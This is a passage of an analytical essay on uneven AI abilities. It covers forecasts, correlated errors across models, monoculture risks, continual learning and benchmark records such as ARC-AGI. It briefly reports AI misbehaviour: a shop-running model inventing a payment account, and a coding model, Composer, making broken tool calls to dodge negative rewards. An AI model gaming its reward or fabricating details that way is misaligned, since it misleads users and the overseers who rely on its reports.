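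Whether anyone can check a task also depends partly on how good the models are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year span to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a marking scheme would have had nothing to mark, and the job would have looked uncheckable. A detailed score showed steady progress throughout, while a pass-or-fail verdict made the ability seem to appear suddenly. This is only one job, and it is easier to check than most because there is a finished result to compare with. But it suggests that some tasks are now listed as uncheckable because models are still bad at them.

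Todd's argument also relies on skill carrying over from tasks that are easy to check to ones that aren't. Mitchell's argument about poor generalisation gives some reason to doubt this. Todd expects four more years of current trends to make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. This is a weaker claim than his opening one about gaps filling in, because "many" leaves room for a few lasting weaknesses.

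### Pueyo's growing frontier

The writer Tomas Pueyo makes a similar forecast with fewer assumptions in a drawing widely shared on X, which Alberto Romero describes in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*. A circle stands for everything people can do, and an irregular blob stands for AI. At first the blob is small and lies inside the circle, and AI is a fun toy. As the blob grows, some of its spikes break through the circle while hollows remain inside, and people ask how AI can fail such dumb tasks. In the end the blob covers the circle and spreads so far beyond it that its whole edge lies outside human ability, though that edge may still be jagged.

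Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", made this point in *The Shape of AI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in December 2025. If AI ends up running a vending machine better than any person could, he argued, it hardly matters that it is better suited to other work. Toner describes the real case behind the example, in which a model ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes made up the account that customers were supposed to pay into, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

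Pueyo's argument works even if the curves aren't parallel. In the table above, models that improve at a quarter of the speed still match people after eight years and pass them soon afterwards. But the argument assumes that every ability will keep rising until it passes the human level, and that the human level will stay roughly where it is. The human level probably will stay there for the next decade or two. Mollick's reply is about whether every ability will keep rising.

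Mollick thought the frontier might be so jagged that we would get "supersmart AIs which never quite fully overlap with human tasks". His main example was memory. A language model doesn't permanently learn from the new tasks it does, so it starts each job without the experience of the last one. A group of scientists had recently tried to map AI ability and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory. AI companies were working on the problem, but he thought it might be harder than they expected.

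Mollick illustrated this with drawings by the data scientist Colin Fraser, who had redrawn Pueyo's blob as a spiky star. As models improve, the spikes get longer but the valleys between them barely move. Romero sums this up by saying that raising the ceiling of capabilities is trivial but raising the floor is hard. He rejects as incomplete at best the idea that general AI might therefore be "geometrically impossible" because a star never becomes a circle. Fraser's last version shows people as a star too, with long spikes for social intuition and handling objects and deep valleys for probability and arithmetic.

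The geometry doesn't settle much, though, because one shape covers another if it reaches further in every direction, whether either is a circle or a star. Pueyo and Fraser disagree about whether the weaknesses are closing, which a drawing can't show. One of Romero's examples of a deep weakness was the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score with the more favourable software. Memory is a better example for Mollick's side because it may be a missing part of the design, so more training of the usual kind could improve every other ability without improving memory. But an engineer might add the missing part, and the weakness could then close very quickly.

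Mollick has since moved some way towards Pueyo. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He asked it to recreate a famously brutal literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The model wrote about the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems from his published scholarship. Mollick found no major errors in the work, which he thinks would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but identified none of them on its own.

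Mollick concludes that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. That seems too generous about leading models in general, given how many easy counting questions GPT-6 Astra fails. He may well be right about written work, where the remaining weaknesses are in taste and judgement. Models probably had poor taste in 2025 too, but their more obvious mistakes made it harder to notice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) quotes Mollick as now wondering "a bit anxiously, how long it will last".

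### Automated research as the repair

Some forecasters expect automated AI research to fix whatever weaknesses models still have, so nobody needs to work out in advance how each one will be fixed. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that once AI could do an AI researcher's job, vast numbers of copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

This was speculation at the time, but there are now some measurements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. They all now expect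 a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By this term they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones.

Todd adds that current methods need a great deal of practice, and these researchers could look for a more efficient learning algorithm that needs less. Finding one is probably itself a verifiable task, because a researcher can train a small model with the new method and measure how much it learns from a fixed amount of data. Todd thinks they could find one in as little as a year.

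The plan becomes circular if the research depends on the missing skill, but for many of the weaknesses described so far, it doesn't. A researcher who can't count eggs in a photograph can still design a better way to train models to count, because the training pictures can come with the right answers. A researcher who is easy to trick can still study prompt injection. Research taste is an exception, because a model that can't tell which experiments are worth running will waste its effort, including any effort it puts into improving its own taste.

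ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, put numbers on this with a model that splits research taste in two. "Transfer" is how much of an improvement found in small experiments survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well the improvement on a test corresponds to something people actually value. An automated researcher can practise judging transfer, because the full-scale run soon shows whether it was right. Validity is much harder to practise, since tests are easy to game and the real result appears only in use.

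ronbodkin's model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027 if models improve at both skills by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If judgement about validity improves at a sixth of that rate, or half a standard deviation, the date moves back 20 months to February 2029. This result depends on judgement improving at least somewhat and on computing power growing by about 180% a year whatever happens. The rates of improvement are assumptions that nobody has measured.

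A lack of data could prevent the repair even if the researchers had excellent taste. ronbodkin quotes Tom Reed, who argues that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will become available only as companies deploy models throughout the economy. An automated laboratory can't look up what customers will want from a product that doesn't exist yet, or learn it from simulated customers. Similarly, a better learning algorithm might let a model master the finance job at Georgetown in a week instead of six months, but the model would still have to spend that week in the office with the people who know which documents are out of date.

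Responding to a chart on which Anthropic tracks how much of its research and development AI can handle, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks is not the same as automating the process they belong to, or speeding it up. He cites software as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers. These companies ship somewhat faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. He also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will have increasingly similar ideas.

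METR's estimate counts somewhat against him because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the number of tasks people hand over. But its lower end, 1.3 times, would fit his account of moderate gains quite well.

People who have thought hard about this disagree less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives a better than 50% chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The more sceptical Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so even he expects the weaknesses to close eventually, though he thinks it will probably take more than a decade.

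### A record of broken limits

Sceptics have often named a limit shortly before a model passed it, and people who expected rapid progress have made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, documented one such error in her own forecast unusually well. She was forecasting METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

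In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the old trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. In February METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of around 12 hours. In early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew her forecast and guessed instead that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

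She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was persuaded because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. It still solved only four of them reliably.

METR published its latest measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the model had already reached the upper part of Cotra's January range. At that rate of doubling, 40 hours in September becomes between 70 and 90 by the end of December, so her March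 guess may turn out too high.

The comparison is rough, partly because METR has changed its set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take barely changes the doubling time, but that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Cotra's main conclusion, that January's forecast was too cautious, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

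She also suggests that models' weakness at long projects could stop mattering before they overcome it. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before. A project that takes months is easier to split, and much of it may be a collection of tasks that each take a week or two. In that case, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could complete projects of any size, with some acting as managers who assign the tasks. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because members of a team rely on a shared understanding of the project that never gets into the written plan. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and she thinks they might manage it for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

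Cotra underestimated how fast AI would progress in software, where models can practise and check their work. She had not named a task that AI would never do. Her mistake is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for similar work, but it is only weak evidence about whether models will overcome their remaining weaknesses, such as judging a research direction or counting eggs.

The record also leaves out many weaknesses that would count against it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that benchmark makers need tests a computer can run quickly and regularly, so they mostly choose clean tasks with definite answers, which are also the easiest for developers to train for. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on one OpenAI benchmark, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted.

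Suppose people list 100 weaknesses they expect to last, 80 at easy-to-check tasks and 20 at hard-to-check ones. Three years later, models have overcome 60 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. Somebody who collects failed predictions now has 62 examples, but only two involve hard-to-check tasks. Anyone who used the collection to predict that models will overcome the other 18 weaknesses at hard-to-check tasks would be far too confident.

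Timing makes this worse. When AI does something that people predicted it never would, they remember the day, but no day can prove such a prediction right. Even a weakness that has lasted for ten years counts as one that hasn't closed yet. To find out how often weaknesses close, one would have to start with a list that people wrote before they knew the results, then count the ones still open at a date fixed in advance.

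## Why one weakness in an AI differs from one weakness in a person

A good lawyer who can't do arithmetic can hire an accountant and keep practicing law. Sometimes we can treat a model that proves theorems but miscounts eggs the same way, and leave the counting to somebody else. But the lawyer's weakness does little harm for reasons that may not hold for software that runs in a million places at once.

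### The lawyer and the accountant

Suppose a lawyer and an accountant each work 40 hours a week. The lawyer needs one set of accounts a week, and the accountant needs one contract.

| | Hours per contract | Hours per set of accounts | Contracts given up for each set of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Accountant | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

If they work alone, the lawyer spends ten hours on the accounts and has time for 15 contracts. The accountant spends eight hours on the contract and has time for eight sets of accounts. If they swap one contract for one set of accounts, the lawyer writes 20 contracts and keeps 19, which is four more than working alone, while the accountant prepares ten sets and keeps nine, which is one more.

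The accountant has a comparative advantage in accounts, which means giving up less other work than the lawyer to produce them. To prepare one set of accounts, the accountant gives up writing half a contract, while the lawyer gives up writing five.

The swap takes two hours of the lawyer's week, however bad the lawyer is at arithmetic, so getting better at arithmetic would hardly help. A lawyer who learned to do the accounts in three hours, faster than the accountant, would have 37 hours left, enough for 18.5 contracts rather than the 19 possible with the swap.

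All this requires the lawyer to know about the weakness and to find somebody who is good at accounts. The accounts also have to be easy to hand over.

### Five colleagues and five copies

If each person in a job has a 20% chance of lacking a certain skill, independently of the others, the chance that all five members of a team lack it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Five copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so if one copy lacks the skill, they all do. If the model also has a 20% chance of lacking the skill, the chance that all five copies lack it is still 20%.

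On average, four members of either team have the skill. But the copies have it five times over or not at all, and a team often needs only one member who can do the job. (The 0.03% flatters people a little, since colleagues often went to the same schools and learned the same bad habits.)

A firm can try to get variety by buying its second model from another developer, but this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

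On the first set, having the same developer raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. The two best models on the market, which most firms would like to buy, are therefore especially likely to fail in the same way.

Random choice is a low bar, though, because some wrong answers tempt everybody. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a comparison with people. Nine models from seven developers judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli took their majority view as correct. A formula from survey statistics then converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

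n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind could not raise n above about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered n to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. By the same formula, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

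The comparison is biased in favour of people because the answers counted as correct came from the same crowd as the human panels. But on a separate test with fixed answers, the nine models together were also worth only about two independent votes.

Larger pools of models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Voting among the models can't solve those 17, because none of the models gave the right answer. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a few faulty answer keys would inflate it.

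Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the advice to use another developer's model most directly. They measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

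Among 15 open models, pairs from different families had a lower average correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair accepted the same false claim almost as often as both models in a same-family pair (8.9% versus 9.8%), and slightly more often under another way of reading the models' verdicts (8.9% versus 8.4%).

The same formula can be applied to the missing skill, assuming that gaps in skill are as correlated as these errors.

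| Team of two | Chance that both lack the skill |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 20% |
| Models from two families (ρ = 0.26) | 8.2% |
| The same, but the second model has only a 10% chance of lacking it | 5.1% |
| Two people with unrelated gaps | 4% |

So it is well worth using a different model instead of a second copy of the same one. Once a firm has two different models, making one of them more accurate helps more than worrying about who built it.

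Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this correlation is real. Two models that pass easy questions and fail hard ones will look correlated even if they have nothing else in common. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, accounting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

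However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a second experiment showed that this was risky. When the sample contained only OpenAI's models, any question they all failed counted as hard, and the correlation between the models became indistinguishable from noise. The correlation reappeared as the sample grew to include other developers' models.

A firm choosing a second model to work alongside its first needs to know whether a question is hard for people. If every model fails to count eggs, egg-counting is "hard" by Jo and colleagues' method and the models' errors look independent, but adding a second model still won't get the eggs counted. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each question. On each of the three sets of questions, this measure explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voters.

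### One flaw repeated everywhere

Suppose 1,000 insurance clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten of them will misread it, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If one model with the same 1% chance replaces them all, there is a 99% chance that it reads the rule correctly and a 1% chance that it gets every claim wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but an insurer can budget for the mistakes of ten clerks and might not survive getting every claim wrong.

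A shared flaw is also harder for its victims to escape. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, whose job applications kept failing. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, they would pick the same quarter, and 75% would get none. Some of those applicants were presumably wrong for the job, so not every exclusion is a mistake.

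Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the harm from firms sharing a hiring algorithm. Sharing one changes who misses out on a job, but not necessarily how many people do. If 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. When the firms share an algorithm and the first firm hires its top choice, the candidate it ranked second becomes the next firm's first choice.

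That reply works where the number of places is fixed, but not for medical scans or tax returns, where one person's bad result doesn't free a place for anyone else. A model that misreads a certain kind of tumour can misread it in every hospital that uses the model.

Attackers can also reuse a text that fools one copy of a model, because it will probably fool the others, whereas a fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next.

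Sensible advice can create a shared weakness when everybody gets it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), programmers who leave a choice to an AI coding tool converge on common defaults, while the choices they make themselves stay varied. If thousands of programs rely on the same library because AI tools keep suggesting it, one security hole in that library exposes them all.

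Repetition also multiplies strengths, and whether it helps or hurts overall depends on the work. *On Jaggedness* (2026) distinguishes work where one success is enough from work where one failure can be catastrophic. A single correct proof settles a mathematical problem, even if 10,000 other attempts failed. A chatbot that talks to millions of people may do irreversible harm to a few of them, and its good conversations with everyone else don't undo that.

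### Learning on the job

If a colleague shows the lawyer a mistake, the lawyer is less likely to repeat it next week. Most deployed models have the memory problem Mollick described, because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models about "5/10" at these tasks, and they did not improve. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but the model kept none of that improvement in the next session. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

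Patel's analogy is a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and then leaves written advice for the next. No student will play well on the first try, however good the advice becomes, because players have to develop the skill themselves. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Daniel Kokotajlo put the even-odds date at the end of 2028 because he expected automated research to speed up the search for a method. Ryan Greenblatt thought the gap was one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both.

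The obstacle is partly technical. *When Memories Get Good* explains that updating a model's weights during use usually either makes it forget things it knew or changes it only slightly, because a day's work contains so little useful data. The post suggests that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could stand in for real learning.

In 2026 companies have mostly taken that approach. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that save lessons and human corrections from one session to the next. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, used this to cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. Anthropic then added "dreaming", which runs between sessions. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming can review up to 100 past sessions, remove duplicate and outdated entries, and build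 a new, organised memory.

These are still notes for the next student, but Rakuten's result suggests that notes can be enough for a good deal of office work. They work when a correction can be put into words, such as "This portal rejects forms without a department code," and the finance job at Georgetown seems to involve many facts of that kind. An editor's sense of when a clip drags probably can't be written down, so Patel is more convincing about his own editors than about office work in general. He still makes the saxophone argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026.

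The feedback also has to contain the answer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents learn only that they failed, while others also receive the correct sequence of actions. An agent that knows only that it failed may record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because it can't check whether its new idea is right. When a person makes a mistake, a helpful colleague usually explains both what to avoid and what to do instead.

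Agents learn from experience without a teacher, though less flexibly than people. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with agents built on Claude models as they played unfamiliar games over several rounds. After their score dropped, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The agents tended to repeat a strategy that worked reasonably well, while people more often tried something else. The best students did better than the agents in games that required new strategies, but worse in games that depended on long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

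### One repair for every copy

A developer who fixes a weakness in one copy of a model by changing its weights can give the fix to every copy, which no training course can do for people. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already improves its model this way. The model, Composer, proposes changes to users' programs. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Every user gets the improvements, though they are small. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

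Whether such a repair is worth making depends on how many people need it. Suppose teaching one employee a skill takes $200 of a colleague's time, and retraining a model to have that skill costs $500,000. If 100,000 employees need the skill, teaching them costs $20 million and retraining is much cheaper, but if only five people in one laboratory need it, teaching them costs $1,000 and nobody will retrain a model.

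Patel gives a real case of the second kind in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and easy to train for. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it makes no sense to build a training process for every such small task when a person just learns it.

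Retraining tends to fix the weaknesses that many customers share and leave those that matter only in one workplace. Human weaknesses don't follow this pattern, because teaching a person costs about the same whether the lesson is useful in one office or everywhere.

A shared flaw may also be easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when every hiring decision comes from one algorithm, discrimination is easier to detect and remove than when it arises from many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. This assumes that someone is looking for discrimination and has access to the results.

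A new flaw in an AI model spreads to its users as easily as a repair does, whereas a person's bad habit usually affects only one office. Composer at one point learned to make broken tool calls (failed requests to other software) to avoid negative rewards, and Cursor had to change the reward. The loss of understanding that Mowshowitz noticed in GPT-6.2 Astra reached everyone who switched to that model.

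Patel expects far larger benefits once models can learn on the job, because copies of a model could pool what they learn, and one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He also expects diminishing returns, since the first 1,000 agents working as consultants would learn much more than the next 1,000.

In his newer essay, he predicts that AI minds will become more diverse as they learn from different experiences. He counts fewer than five prominent ones today, all quite similar. But copies that pool everything they learn would become alike again. Developers will want to pool this learning to improve their models, so customers may never get the variety that would protect them from shared errors.

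### Who supplies the missing skill

If one lawyer can't do arithmetic, a city's accountants gain one client and their fees don't change. Suppose instead that every law firm switches to the same AI model, which can't do arithmetic, and legal work becomes so cheap that five times as many contracts are worth writing. If each contract needs an hour of accounting, the city's accountants face five times as much of this work. Their fees rise until some clients go without, more people train as accountants, or somebody finds a substitute.

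In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) apply similar reasoning to decisions. They separate prediction (estimating how likely each outcome is) from judgement (weighing how much each outcome matters). Where AI supplies only the predictions, they expect people with good judgement to earn more. This part of their argument is better treated as theory, because they support it with a study that MIT has disowned.

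Their evidence for the reverse case is better. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that call-centre workers solved 14% more problems per hour on average when they used an AI tool. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely improved. The tool supplied much of what experienced staff already knew, so their experience gave them less of an advantage.

A weakness shared by all AI models raises people's pay for the missing skill only if few people have it. Nearly every adult can count the eggs in a tray, so people could earn very little for doing it even if no AI could do it reliably. The practical knowledge of Toner's German scientist is much rarer, and if AI can't supply it, the people who have it could charge a great deal.

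The price of any substitute limits what people can charge for work that an AI model does badly. A language model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, so accountants won't earn much by doing its arithmetic. Software that checks totals, or a small model trained for a single task, can fill other gaps.

But substitutes aren't always cheap. When Claude Fable 5 used image-analysis code on Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles, each puzzle cost $7.63. A person needed half a minute per puzzle, which costs 25 cents at $30 an hour, so the person was about 30 times cheaper and also far more accurate. If the model's cost fell tenfold each year, it would be cheaper than the person within two years, but it would still have to become more accurate.

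Human skills can also suddenly stop being scarce. A lawyer who learns to do sums takes one client from the accountants, but a model that learns can take all the business that lawyers bring them, as soon as the developer releases the new version. People whose pay depends on a gap in AI's abilities are therefore at more risk than ordinary specialists. The risk is greatest for skills that many customers want, because those are the skills worth retraining a model for.

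### When the two cases become alike

A weakness in an AI does about as little harm as the lawyer's when other available models don't share it, the people using the model know about it, and they can cheaply hand the affected work to someone else.

Today's models don't vary enough to meet the first condition fully. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges' errors would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, which is still below the human panels. For now, a model is often best paired with a person or an ordinary program, because their errors differ from a language model's.

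An AI model's weaknesses are in one respect easier to know than a person's, because every copy of the model shares them. A firm has to discover each one only once, at least until the next version comes out, whereas a manager has to discover each new employee's weak points separately. Patel notes that hiring is hard because it is so difficult to tell who is good.

How much work a person must take over from an AI depends mainly on how the work divides. *On Jaggedness* argues that if people can easily separate the tasks, each one goes to whoever does it better, and an uneven AI can be very useful long before its worst abilities reach human level. Suppose a firm has ten client files with ten tasks in each, and the AI does 90 of the 100 tasks well. If the firm can separate the tasks, a person does the other ten. If the AI or a person must handle each file whole, and every file contains one task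 the AI does badly, a person does all 100. If the ten tasks the AI does badly are all in one file, a person takes that file and the AI does the other nine.

Firms have an incentive to redesign jobs to make the work easier to divide between AI and people, and an AI that could predict which tasks to pass to a person would do some of the dividing itself. The lawyer and the accountant could divide their work without redesigned jobs or such predictions, because contracts and accounts were already separate tasks.

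## Whether particular weaknesses have lasted from model to model

A few well-known failures now have enough dated results to follow them from one generation of models to the next.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The clearest record comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it without training. The puzzles are therefore within ordinary people's reach, though the average person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

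ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game. The scores below come mainly from ARC Prize, and those for ARC-AGI-3 all use its standard software.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
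| March 2026 | Leading models | | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% or 81.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |

Mowshowitz gave the lower figure for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Faisal (2026) gave the higher one in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

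The weakness at grid puzzles disappeared in little more than a year, and not only in the most expensive models. In ARC Prize's contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a freely available model that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four graphics chips for twelve hours.

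The games are a more disputed case because the software matters so much. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the adapted software. But the model had also improved a great deal. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes to the software only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

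With the standard software, a model keeps only the notes it writes, not its earlier reasoning. On the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted software and 35.2% with the standard software. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with notes alone. By that standard, some of the weakness remains, though it now looks more like a problem with memory than with working out unfamiliar rules.

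Before the launch, ARC Prize also expected one weakness to last, in that even a model that could solve the games would need many more moves than a person because it would have to explore more. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted software, used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he suspected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Results on the games can't answer that question, since the games have fixed goals and rules that never change.

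ARC-AGI-3 exposed a weakness that models already had. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, and the models of 2025 would presumably have failed ARC-AGI-3 as well. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Low scores on that test may also reflect an existing weakness rather than a new one.

### Humanity's First Exam

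Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, covers many elementary failures. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group tests one skill, and its four questions differ in details such as names, order or layout. In one question, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 18 models six tries at every question, without tools.

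If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, its scores for that question are:

single try = c / 6

at least one of four tries = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

all four tries = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if a is smaller than b. The formulas give two probabilities for four tries drawn at random from the six: that at least one is a success, and that all four are.

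| Correct out of six | Single try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a whole group, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four "all four" scores to get the chance that 16 tries, four at each question, all succeed. They also calculate the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds, and call the difference between the two the family reliability gap. The first chance is a very strict score, because a single wrong answer in a group's 24 tries lowers it from 100% to 33.3%.

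The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered 85.8% of questions correctly on all 16 tries, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The five best models all scored 100% for at least one success in 16 tries. A model can get this score without being able to answer every question, because it only has to solve one of the four questions in each group. On individual questions, these models' average chance of at least one success in four tries was between 97.0% and 98.4%. Each therefore had roughly 9 to 16 questions that it hardly ever got right.

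### Whether the failures cluster

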